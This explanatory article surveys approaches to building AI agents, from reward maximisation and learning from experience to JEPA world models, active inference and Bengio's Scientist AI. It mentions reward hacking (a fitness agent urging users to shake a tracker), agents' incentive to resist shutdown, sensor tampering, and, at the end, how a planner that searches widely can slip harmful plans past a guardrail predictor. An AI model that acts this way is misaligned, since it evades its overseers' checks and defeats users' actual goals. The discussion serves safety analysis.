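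Silver and colleagues cite AlphaZero as evidence. Its reward was 0 until the end of a game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. From this reward it learned openings, tactics and endgames, which earlier Go researchers had treated as separate problems, and it discovered new opening sequences. But Go has exact rules and an unambiguous result, and AlphaZero never had to learn a language or find out what its opponent wanted.

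"Reward is enough" also suggests that the choice of reward may matter little to whether intelligence develops. An agent that earned 1 point for each round pebble it collected might have to understand tides, persuade people to help, invent tools and eventually run a pebble company. Vamplew and colleagues find this strikingly similar to a thought experiment in which a superintelligent agent uses up the world's resources to make paperclips. If almost any reward can lead to intelligence, an agent's intelligence is not evidence that its reward was a good one.

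TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) dismisses the thesis as almost meaninglessly vague, and objects that Silver and colleagues repeat it instead of offering specific evidence. Part of the thesis is close to true by definition, because Silver and colleagues define a good agent as one that succeeds in maximising reward, perhaps with algorithms that nobody has discovered yet. If high reward in some environment requires language, any agent that earns high reward there can use language. But their further conjecture, that agents learning by trial and error will acquire such abilities in practice, could turn out to be false.

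### How long learning would take

Silver and colleagues set no time limit in their conjecture and offer no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need. An agent that took longer than the age of the universe to learn would therefore satisfy the conjecture, even though it would be useless. Silver and colleagues also accept that learning will fail in some artificial environments.

Suppose an agent gets a reward only after making 20 correct choices in a row, each from ten options. Choosing at random, it would need about 10²⁰ attempts, or roughly 3 trillion years at one attempt per second. If every correct choice earned its own reward, 200 attempts would be enough. The time needed to learn therefore depends heavily on whether the environment rewards smaller successes along the way.

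Silver and colleagues reply that an agent can learn from more than its reward. It can learn to predict its observations, use those predictions to plan, and watch what other agents do. This is a reasonable answer, but it changes what "enough" means, because reward would define the goal while the agent could learn mostly through prediction.

The natural examples also owe much of their ability to evolution. A newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has had a chance to learn about lions. Silver and colleagues agree that such knowledge cannot come from the gazelle's own experience, and credit it to evolution, which they treat as another process that maximises a reward, reproductive success. But animals with nervous systems have been evolving for more than 500 million years. A child who learns to talk in a few years is therefore weak evidence that an agent starting from nothing could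 do so in any practical amount of time. Developers have to supply an artificial agent's starting knowledge in some other way, and for language models they have used human text.

Experiments with language models support the same conclusion. Some models could not learn from reward until a few demonstrations had made success possible, and a better pretrained model gained more from the same reward training. Silver and colleagues argue that human data cannot be sufficient. For example, a large set of recordings of squirrels gathering nuts is unlikely to show how to build a nut-harvesting machine. A model that only predicts also has no basis for choosing between actions. Both points are sound, but they do not show that an agent could manage without human data.

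### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues from the history of AI that general methods work best in the long run. Researchers have repeatedly built their own knowledge of a subject into their programs. This helps at first, but progress levels off, and the breakthrough eventually comes from a simpler method that uses much more computing.

Sutton attributes the pattern to the falling price of computation. If the price halves every two years, the same budget buys about 1,000 times as much after 20 years, but a team's expertise does not grow at that rate. He names search and learning as the two methods that seem to keep improving however much computation is added.

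Sutton's first example is chess, where the program that defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Go programs followed the same course 20 years later, adding learning from self-play to search. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Computer vision moved from hand-designed features to deep neural networks.

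The roboticist Brooks responded about a week later in *A Better Lesson*, linking Sutton's essay to a view common among newcomers to AI, who prefer large learning networks and massive computing power to any specialised structure. But Sutton's own examples still use some specialised structure. Modern vision networks use convolution, which applies the same small filter across the whole image. People built this in because an object looks much the same wherever it appears. The examples also come from fields with a clear measure of success, such as winning a game or transcribing a sentence correctly, so they are weaker evidence about work where people disagree on what counts as success.

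The essay does not settle whether language models are on the right path. Pretraining fits the lesson in that it is a general method that improves with more computing power. But a language model learns mostly what people have already discovered, and Sutton wants agents that can make discoveries themselves.

### Learning from experience

Silver and Sutton extend this argument in their 2025 essay, which divides recent AI into periods. In the "era of simulation", agents mastered games such as Go and StarCraft but could not move from simulators with clear rewards to open-ended problems in the real world. In the "era of human data", agents could handle a much wider range of tasks, because text contains examples of so many. But Silver and Sutton think agents also lost the ability to discover knowledge for themselves.

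In "Welcome to the Era of Experience", David Silver and Richard Sutton expect agents that learn from their own experience to regain the ability to discover knowledge for themselves. They argue that human data is not enough. Developers have used up most of the data that could improve a strong model, or soon will, and existing data doesn't contain new theorems or technologies. An agent's own experience can improve as the agent does, because a stronger agent attempts harder things.

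Proponents cite AlphaProof, which learned to write formal mathematical proofs, as their leading example. It started from about 100,000 proofs that people had written over many years, then generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Silver and Sutton also imagine agents trained to reason like people of earlier periods. An agent trained 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each way of thinking by making predictions and running experiments, and Silver and Sutton argue that an agent would have to do the same.

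Unlike chatbots, their future agents would each have one continuous stream of experience lasting months or years. Most language models of the time carried little or nothing from one conversation to the next. The agents would also act through computers and laboratory equipment as well as in dialogue, and they would be free to find ways of reasoning that do not imitate human thought.

The most important change Silver and Sutton propose is to base reward on the measured consequences of an agent's actions. In RLHF, a person judges an answer before anyone has acted on it, so the agent cannot learn a better strategy that the judge fails to appreciate. For example, an expert reading a cake recipe can only guess whether it is good, while someone who eats the cake can report how it tasted. Users would choose the goal, and a neural network would translate a request such as "improve my fitness" into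 a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps. The network would adjust that reward when the user was dissatisfied.

The evidence from AlphaProof is strongest for tasks that resemble formal proof, where a computer can check each attempt quickly and exactly. Many of the consequences in Silver and Sutton's examples take much longer to appear. If a tutoring agent learned from one exam result per pupil per year, a million pupils would need a century to produce 100 million results. Each result would also depend on many things besides the tutoring. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that real-world trials take time, and suggest that this may slow AI's improvement of itself.

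Rewards based on measured consequences are also only proxies for what users want. A fitness agent could raise the step count by suggesting that the user shake the tracker. Silver and Sutton expect user feedback to correct many such errors over time, but they say there is no guarantee of perfect alignment. They also accept that people will have fewer opportunities to intervene when agents act on their own for long periods.

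### A world bigger than the agent

Silver and Sutton assume, in proposing a continuous stream of experience, that an agent should never stop learning. Khurram Javed and Sutton gave a reason for this in 2024 with the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is so much larger than any agent that the agent cannot store the best response to everything in it. The agent does better with an approximate solution that it keeps revising to suit its present situation.

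Suppose the parcel robot can remember the conditions on only 50 paths, and the campus has 1,000. Each month it works in a different area with 50 paths. If it stops learning after the first month, it will know only 5% of the paths it eventually travels. If it keeps replacing old entries with new ones, it soon knows every path it is currently using. Continual learning therefore helps even though the paths never change.

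*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) gives the idea a mathematical form. Earlier work imposed a limit on the agent's memory or computing, which seems arbitrary when developers can always build a larger agent. This paper instead treats the agent as a program running inside its environment, like a pattern of cells in Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which simple local rules can carry out any computation. An agent that is part of its environment has less capacity than the whole, however large it grows. AIXI avoids this limit only because it stands outside the environment and has unlimited computing power.

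They then define a quantity called interactivity, which is high when an agent's future behaviour is complex but the agent can predict it from past experience. They prove that an agent's capacity limits its interactivity, and that an agent which stops learning falls short of the highest interactivity it could achieve. This does not show that continual learning always earns more reward. In their experiments, they measure interactivity as the improvement in prediction over an otherwise similar agent that stops learning, so an agent that stops learning has zero interactivity by construction.

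Their experiments also show that continual learning is technically difficult. Standard deep networks struggled to sustain interactivity, while deep linear networks, which can represent far fewer functions, sustained more of it as they grew.

Developers of language models have a partial answer to the big world hypothesis. A deployed model usually has fixed parameters, but it can adapt by reading new text, searching for information and keeping notes in files. For the parcel robot, a map in a file would be as good as a map in memory. It is less clear that notes can replace practice when a task requires a new skill, such as handling an unfamiliar instrument.

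### Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab

Silver and Sutton have each helped to start a company based on these ideas. Kahn (2026) reported in January that David Silver, who had led reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind, was leaving to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. In April the company raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion, in what Fortune (2026) describes as Europe's largest seed investment. The investors include the British government's Sovereign AI (2026), and Google Cloud (2026) announced in June that it would supply specialised computing infrastructure.

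Ineffable plans to build what Silver calls a superlearner. Huang and Lin write in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that this system would discover all its knowledge, from basic movement to major intellectual breakthroughs, through its own experience and without pretraining. Both work for Sequoia, a venture capital firm that has invested in Ineffable.

Ineffable's plan is more radical than Silver's earlier examples. AlphaProof began with human proofs, and although AlphaZero began without human games, it had a perfect simulator and an exact reward. Silver and Sutton themselves say that agents of that kind never made the step from simulation to open-ended problems, and that later systems got their breadth from human data. Ineffable will have to achieve similar breadth without that data.

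Sutton and his former student Javed have founded Oak Lab. Sequoia's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* describes their goal as a trillion-parameter model that keeps learning from its own experience and stays coherent. The main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones. Sutton calls it "totally curable" with the ideas behind their continual backprop algorithm. He estimates that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence.

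Sutton and Javed think training on synthetic data is a mistake, because the big world hypothesis implies that any simulator is far simpler than the world. Their objection would also apply to Ineffable if its superlearner learned mainly in simulation, since it could then discover only what its simulators allowed for.

In September 2026, Fortune reported on recruitment at Ineffable. Money, senior staff and a computing contract show that investors take the plan seriously, but they do not show whether it will work. The most direct test of Ineffable's approach would be whether an agent could acquire language or scientific skill without learning from human text. For Oak Lab, it would be whether a large network could keep learning for months without losing what it already knew.

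### Whether pretraining and reward training are enough

A less radical view is that developers already have the essential methods: pretraining a model on human data, training it with reward on harder and longer tasks, and giving it tools and a way to keep notes. On this view, the agent starts from human data but can go beyond it.

The mathematical results of 2026 support this view. OpenAI's models learned from human data first and still proved the local smoothing conjecture, so learning from human data first does not limit a system to what people already know. The proof is consistent with Silver and Sutton's claim that imitation in isolation was unlikely to reach superhuman ability. They also wrote that existing technology, with the right algorithms, was already a strong enough foundation for the era of experience. This view does conflict with the plan to leave out pretraining altogether.

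Without pretraining on text, a system would need far more experience to learn, because pass/fail rewards provide much less information. A superlearner could make up some of the difference by learning to predict what it observes. But it would still have to rediscover facts that a pretrained model can learn from text, including the results of experiments that took people years.

An agent that learns without human examples may avoid human habits of thought. AlphaZero found strategies for chess and Go that changed how people play, and a model trained on human games might have been slower to find them. In games, learning from scratch takes only computing time, because a program can play millions of games against itself without harming anyone. An agent that learned chemistry or medicine this way would have to make its early mistakes in a laboratory or with patients, unless someone first built a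 simulator accurate enough to learn from.

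## Proposals that replace reward maximisation

Silver and Sutton would keep the reward maximiser and rely less on human data. Other researchers keep the learned predictions but change or remove the optimiser. Some do this to avoid the trial and error of reward training, and others because they fear what a capable reward maximiser would do.

### Asking for a high return

The Decision Transformer, which Lili Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021, treats choosing an action as a prediction problem. *ACT* (2023) explains that the method labels each step of a recorded episode with its return-to-go, the sum of rewards from that step to the end of the episode. A transformer of the same type as GPT-2 then learns to predict the recorded action from the return-to-go and the preceding events. To use the network, someone specifies a target return. The network predicts which action usually precedes such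 a return, the agent carries it out, and the program subtracts the reward received from the target before the next step. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that a much smaller, simpler network does as well on most tasks, so the return-to-go label seems to matter more than the transformer.

The action that usually precedes a high return is not always the one with the highest expected return. Suppose a gamble gives 10 points with a probability of 0.1 and otherwise nothing, while a safe action always gives 5. The training records contain 100 examples of each, and ten of the gambles gave 10 points. A network trained on these records and asked for a return of 10 chooses the gamble, even though it gives only 1 point on average.

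A target of 5 would produce the safe action, but someone would have to know that 5 is the best reliable return. Even the right target can fail, as *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows with a case in which a safe action always pays 1, and a gamble pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5 overall. If the records contain both actions equally often, a third of the episodes that ended with 1 were gambles. A network given a target of 1 therefore gambles a third of the time and averages −0.17. More data would not help, because the network has already learned the frequencies correctly.

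Paster and colleagues proved that, even with unlimited data, such an agent reliably achieves its target only if selecting the episodes that met the target leaves the environment's probabilities unchanged. Selecting the episodes that ended with 10 points raises the apparent chance of winning the gamble from 0.1 to 1. Their repair, ESPER, has three steps:

1. Sort the episodes into groups that reflect what the agent did, but that do not help a second network predict how the environment responds.
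2. Calculate the average return of each group.
3. Train the policy to predict actions from the state and the group's average return.

In the first example, the gambles form a group with an average of 1 and the safe actions form a group with an average of 5. The highest available target is now 5, which leads to the safe action. On a scale where the best possible policy scores 1, ESPER scored 0.81 at the puzzle game 2048, compared with 0.57 for the Decision Transformer and 0.70 for conservative Q-learning, a method that estimates values from recorded data. At Connect Four against an opponent that plays partly at random, ESPER scored 0.99, the Decision Transformer 0.80 and conservative Q-learning 0.61.

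The Decision Transformer also has trouble combining the good parts of different episodes. Suppose the parcel robot took a fast path to the library and a slow one to the gate on one trip, and did the reverse on another. A fast leg earns 5 points and a slow one earns 1, so both trips earned 6. No recorded trip earned 10, so the network has no example of the actions that lead to a return of 10. Q-learning would calculate that two fast legs earn 10, because it values each leg separately. *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) lists scores that fit this account. On recordings of a simulated robot in mazes, where combining partial routes matters, the Decision Transformer averaged 22.3 and a form of Q-learning averaged 63.0. On recordings of walking and running, the averages were 75.3 and 77.0.

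*ACT* replaces the return-to-go with an advantage calculated by dynamic programming. Like ESPER, it restores the expected returns that the original method did not use. The policy still learns by supervised prediction, but a user who always requests the highest average return is maximising expected reward by another method.

### Planning in an abstract representation

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, proposed a more extensive redesign in 2022. His agent would learn a world model mostly by watching, then search for actions with a low predicted cost. Designers would hard-code part of the cost, and a learned critic would predict that part's future values. *VJEPA* (2026) summarises the full version as a hierarchy of models that predict over several timescales without reconstructing observations or explicitly modelling rewards. LeCun would use reinforcement learning sparingly, mainly to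 correct the world model or the critic when a plan does not work as predicted.

The world model is a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder turns each image into a list of numbers, called its representation, and a predictor estimates the representation of what comes next or of what is hidden. Unlike DreamerV3's model, a JEPA does not reconstruct images, so it can ignore details that nobody could predict, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree. However, if the encoder gave every image the same representation, the predictions would always be correct but carry no information about the image, so training has to prevent this.

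Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, tested the idea on robot arms. They first trained an encoder with about 1 billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video, by hiding parts of each clip and predicting the representations of those parts. To keep the encoder from giving every clip the same representation, they took the targets from a slowly changing copy of it. They then froze the encoder and trained a 300-million-parameter model to predict how the representation changes after an action. For this they used less than 62 hours of robot recordings, which included failures and had no rewards or task labels.

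The user gives the robot a goal as a photograph. The planner looks for the actions a₁ to a_T that minimise

‖ P(a₁ … a_T; s, z) − z_g ‖₁

where z is the representation of the current image, s is the position of the arm and gripper, P is the predicted representation after the actions, and z_g is the representation of the photograph. The double bars stand for the sum of absolute differences. The robot uses model-predictive control, searching with the cross-entropy method.

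The two test laboratories contributed no training data. The table shows the percentage of successes in 20 attempts, ten in each laboratory. Octo is a model that learned by imitation from a much larger collection of robot recordings.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100 | 100 |
| Grasp a cup | 65 | 15 |
| Grasp a box | 25 | 0 |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80 | 15 |
| Pick up and place a box | 65 | 10 |

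The robot received considerable help with the last two tasks. Assran and colleagues supplied two intermediate photographs, one with the object in the gripper and one with it near its destination. They also chose the camera position by hand after trying several, and limited each movement to about 13 centimetres because the model had rarely seen larger ones. Planning took 16 seconds per action, or nearly five minutes for the 18 actions of a pick-and-place attempt. Cosmos, a model that generates video, took four minutes per action and never completed the pick-and-place tasks. This result supports LeCun's case for predicting representations.

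Planning by minimising the distance to a photograph of the goal works poorly when the robot first has to move away from the goal, for example to get around an obstacle. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) describes the performance of such planners as promising but still limited, and uses a learned value to guide the search.

Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, instead increased the scale. They trained predictors with 22 million to 8 billion parameters on 15,022 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot. The lowest prediction error for an amount of computing C followed

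L(C) = E + A C^(α − γ ln C)

where E is the error that remains however much computing is added, and A, α and γ are fitted constants. A curve fitted to models of up to 2 billion parameters accurately predicted the errors of the larger ones. The estimated floor E was close to the errors already reached, so larger models would gain little from the same data and method. Training on predictions ten steps ahead instead of two lowered the floor. With this training, simulated robots learned to get around an obstacle, whereas small models left the arm stuck on the wrong side.

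When the largest model controlled a real robot with only one photograph of the final goal, it succeeded at 67% of grasps, 50% of lifts and 27% of pick-and-place attempts. Its pick-and-place rate is lower than V-JEPA 2's, probably in part because it had no photographs of intermediate steps. π0.5, a reference model that follows written instructions, succeeded at 53% of pick-and-place attempts but only 5% of grasps and none of the lifts. Zholus and colleagues caution that the two models' results are not directly comparable, because π0.5 was instructed and trained differently.

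These robots learned without reward, and a user can change their goal without retraining them. But their planner minimises a cost, which is mathematically the same as maximising a reward with the opposite sign. The planner can still exploit errors in its world model, and the cost can omit something that matters. For example, if the goal is a photograph of a cup on a shelf, the cost does not penalise breaking a plate outside the picture.

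### Active inference

Active inference comes from neuroscience, where Karl Friston and colleagues proposed one principle to explain both perception and action. The agent has a model of how hidden states s produce observations o, and a distribution P(o) that gives high probability to the observations it prefers. It judges each policy π by its expected free energy,

G(π) = −E{ ln P(o) } − E{ KL( Q(s | o, π) ‖ Q(s | π) ) }

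and favours policies with a low G. Here Q(s | π) is the agent's belief about the state before it sees the result of the policy, and Q(s | o, π) is its belief afterwards. The first term is low when the agent expects to observe what it prefers. The second subtracts the expected information gain, which measures how far the new observation is likely to change the agent's beliefs.

A designer can express any reward r(o) in this form by setting ln P(o) to r(o)/β plus a constant. The first term then amounts to expected reward, and the main difference from reward maximisation is that the agent also values information. In the example of AIXI's two possible worlds, a safe action earns 0.5 and a risky one earns 1 with probability 0.2 and otherwise 0. One risky attempt reveals which world the agent is in, an information gain of 0.50. With β at 1, the risky action scores 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 and the safe one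 0.5, so the active inference agent chooses the risky action even on its last step. AIXI would choose the safe action on that step because it could no longer use what it learned. With β at 0.5, rewards count double, so the risky action scores 0.9 and the safe one 1.0, and the active inference agent also chooses the safe action on its last step.

Active inference also treats preferences as a distribution to match. If the agent observes the state directly, G is the KL divergence between its predicted and preferred distributions over outcomes. Suppose the parcel robot's preferred distribution has 90% of parcels arriving on time. A policy that delivers 90% of parcels on time has a G of 0, while one that delivers all of them on time has a G of 0.105 and is therefore worse. A reward maximiser that earned points for each on-time delivery would choose the second policy. The KL penalty in language-model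 training has an effect similar to that of G.

Supporters value active inference for deriving exploration from the same principle as perception. Beren Millidge, Alexander Tschantz and Christopher Buckley disputed that derivation in 2021, showing that the information term does not follow from just extending free energy to future observations. The term may still be useful, as are the exploration bonuses that reinforcement learning researchers add by hand. Most demonstrations have involved small problems, so there is less evidence that active inference scales than that reward training does. It also offers no obvious protection against an agent tampering with its own sensors, because the agent's preferences are about what it observes.

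### Programs written from source code

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a language model can replace reinforcement learning on individual tasks if it can read the environment's source code. The code specifies exactly how actions change the environment and what earns reward, so it can serve as the world model in place of a learned one. They gave the code to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running on the language model GPT-6 Astra. Codex wrote a control program, tested it, revised it and kept the version with the best score. It could use up to 1,600 episodes, including failed attempts. The finished program then ran without the language model and received the same observations as the agents it competed with.

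The programs beat standard model-free methods on 15 of 16 tasks, which included StarCraft battles, grid mazes and simulated vehicles and robots. Model-based methods beat the programs on four tasks. The next table shows how many environment steps each approach needed to reach a set score.

| Task | Fastest reinforcement learning method | Written program |
|---|---|---|
| Find a key and open a door | 400,000 | 1,789 |
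| StarCraft, three units against five | 1,617,569 | 19,409 |
| Five agents spreading out to cover targets | 2,433,333 | 3,158 |
| Land a spacecraft without wind | 1,100,000 | 20,316 |
| Walk on two legs | 633,333 | 529,773 |

People can also read the resulting rules. In one StarCraft program, a unit that shoots from a distance retreats when certain enemies come within 2.8 map units, or within 5.7 just after it fires. For the walking robot, Codex analysed recordings of falls and lowered a speed threshold from 0.29 to 0.22, after which the robot stayed upright in the example shown.

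Reading the source code explains only part of this success. When Zhang and colleagues withheld the code, the average score fell on eight of the 16 tasks, rose on three and stayed the same on five. The benchmarks have been public for years, so GPT-6 Astra may have learned about them in pretraining. Access to the code helped much more on a simulated kitchen task with fixed recordings and few successful examples, where it raised the score from 41 to 96.

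The programs were weaker at precise movement. They averaged 59.9 on recordings of walking and running robots, compared with 80.6 for conservative Q-learning, and 17.4 on tasks with a robotic hand, compared with 34.8 for plain imitation. They could also be narrow. A program written for a battle of eight units against nine could not run with other army sizes. After one revision without further testing, it won 94% of battles of ten against eleven but none of 27 against 30.

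OpenAI had trained GPT-6 Astra with reward, so the experiment replaces reward training on each new task but still depends on earlier reward training. Codex also chose its final programs by their scores, which is another way to search for high reward. The step counts leave out the computing that Codex used. A real kitchen has no source code to read, so a robot's programmer would need a sufficiently accurate simulator of the kitchen.

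### Predicting without pursuing goals

Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, wants to build a powerful predictor without an optimiser. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that the greatest danger comes from combining superhuman intelligence with agency, the ability to act in the world to achieve goals. Almost any goal gives an agent a reason to avoid being switched off, and nobody knows how to specify goals without loopholes. The paper does not consider imitating people a safe alternative, because people also deceive others and protect themselves.

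The proposed Scientist AI combines a world model, which generates theories to explain the data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. If two theories fit the evidence equally well, but one predicts that a drug is harmless and the other that it is deadly, the system should report a 50% chance of death. A system that committed to one theory might confidently predict that the drug is safe. Scientists could use Scientist AI to form hypotheses and design experiments. It could also act as a guardrail for other AI systems by estimating the probability that a proposed action will cause harm and blocking the action if the risk is too high. *AI Safety* (2026) describes an agent that proposes to install a software patch while the predictor forecasts the consequences.

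Bengio and colleagues expect the system to become safer with more computing power, because its training objective has a single best solution, the correct probabilities given the data and the prior. A prediction can also influence what it predicts, as an election forecast may. To address this, they suggest that the system could answer as if it did not exist or could not affect the world.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the training method for Scientist AI and a safety argument. The training data record who made each claim and when, and the system separately estimates whether the claim is true. If a web page states that a medicine works, an ordinary language model learns to write such statements. Scientist AI would learn that a certain author made the statement, and would treat the medicine's effectiveness as one possible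 explanation for it. Training would never reward the system for the effects of its answers, which rules out RLHF.

The paper's main theorem concerns predictors that would cause serious harm even behind a guardrail. It states that

probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with similar training loss, measured before training. C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

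Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because the harms they consider require many coordinated errors. If a harmful plan needed 20 false assurances of safety, each with an independent chance of one in ten, the chance of all 20 would be 10⁻²⁰. They argue that C is small because training contains no signal that favours harmful consequences. Both arguments are plausible, but the theorem gives no values for a real network. If one blind spot produced all 20 false assurances, they would be far more likely than the calculation suggests. The paper also sets requirements for processing the data but gives no finished algorithm.

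According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists to build the system. Fortin (2026) reported in September, in *ALL IN 2026*, that Canada and Germany would provide up to $300 million for the project.

An obvious objection is that users can add the missing planner. The parcel robot's operator could ask the system how likely each route is to be clear, multiply each probability by the points for the delivery, and choose the route with the higher result. A short program could repeat this all day, reporting what happened after each trip. The 2025 paper acknowledges that someone could turn Scientist AI into an unguarded agent in this way, and proposes technical guardrails, security measures and laws to prevent it. The 2026 theorem covers only goals that arise inside the predictor, not misuse or the safety of agents built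 around it. Companies and governments would have strong reasons to build such agents because, as Bengio and colleagues say, competition favours more autonomous systems.

A guardrail would reduce the danger, but a planner that searches widely would find the guardrail's mistakes. Suppose the guardrail's predictor wrongly approves one harmful plan in 1,000, and its errors are independent. A planner that submits 1,000 harmful plans has a 63% chance of getting at least one approved. Operators would have to limit how many plans it can submit, or make the predictor more accurate as the search grows.
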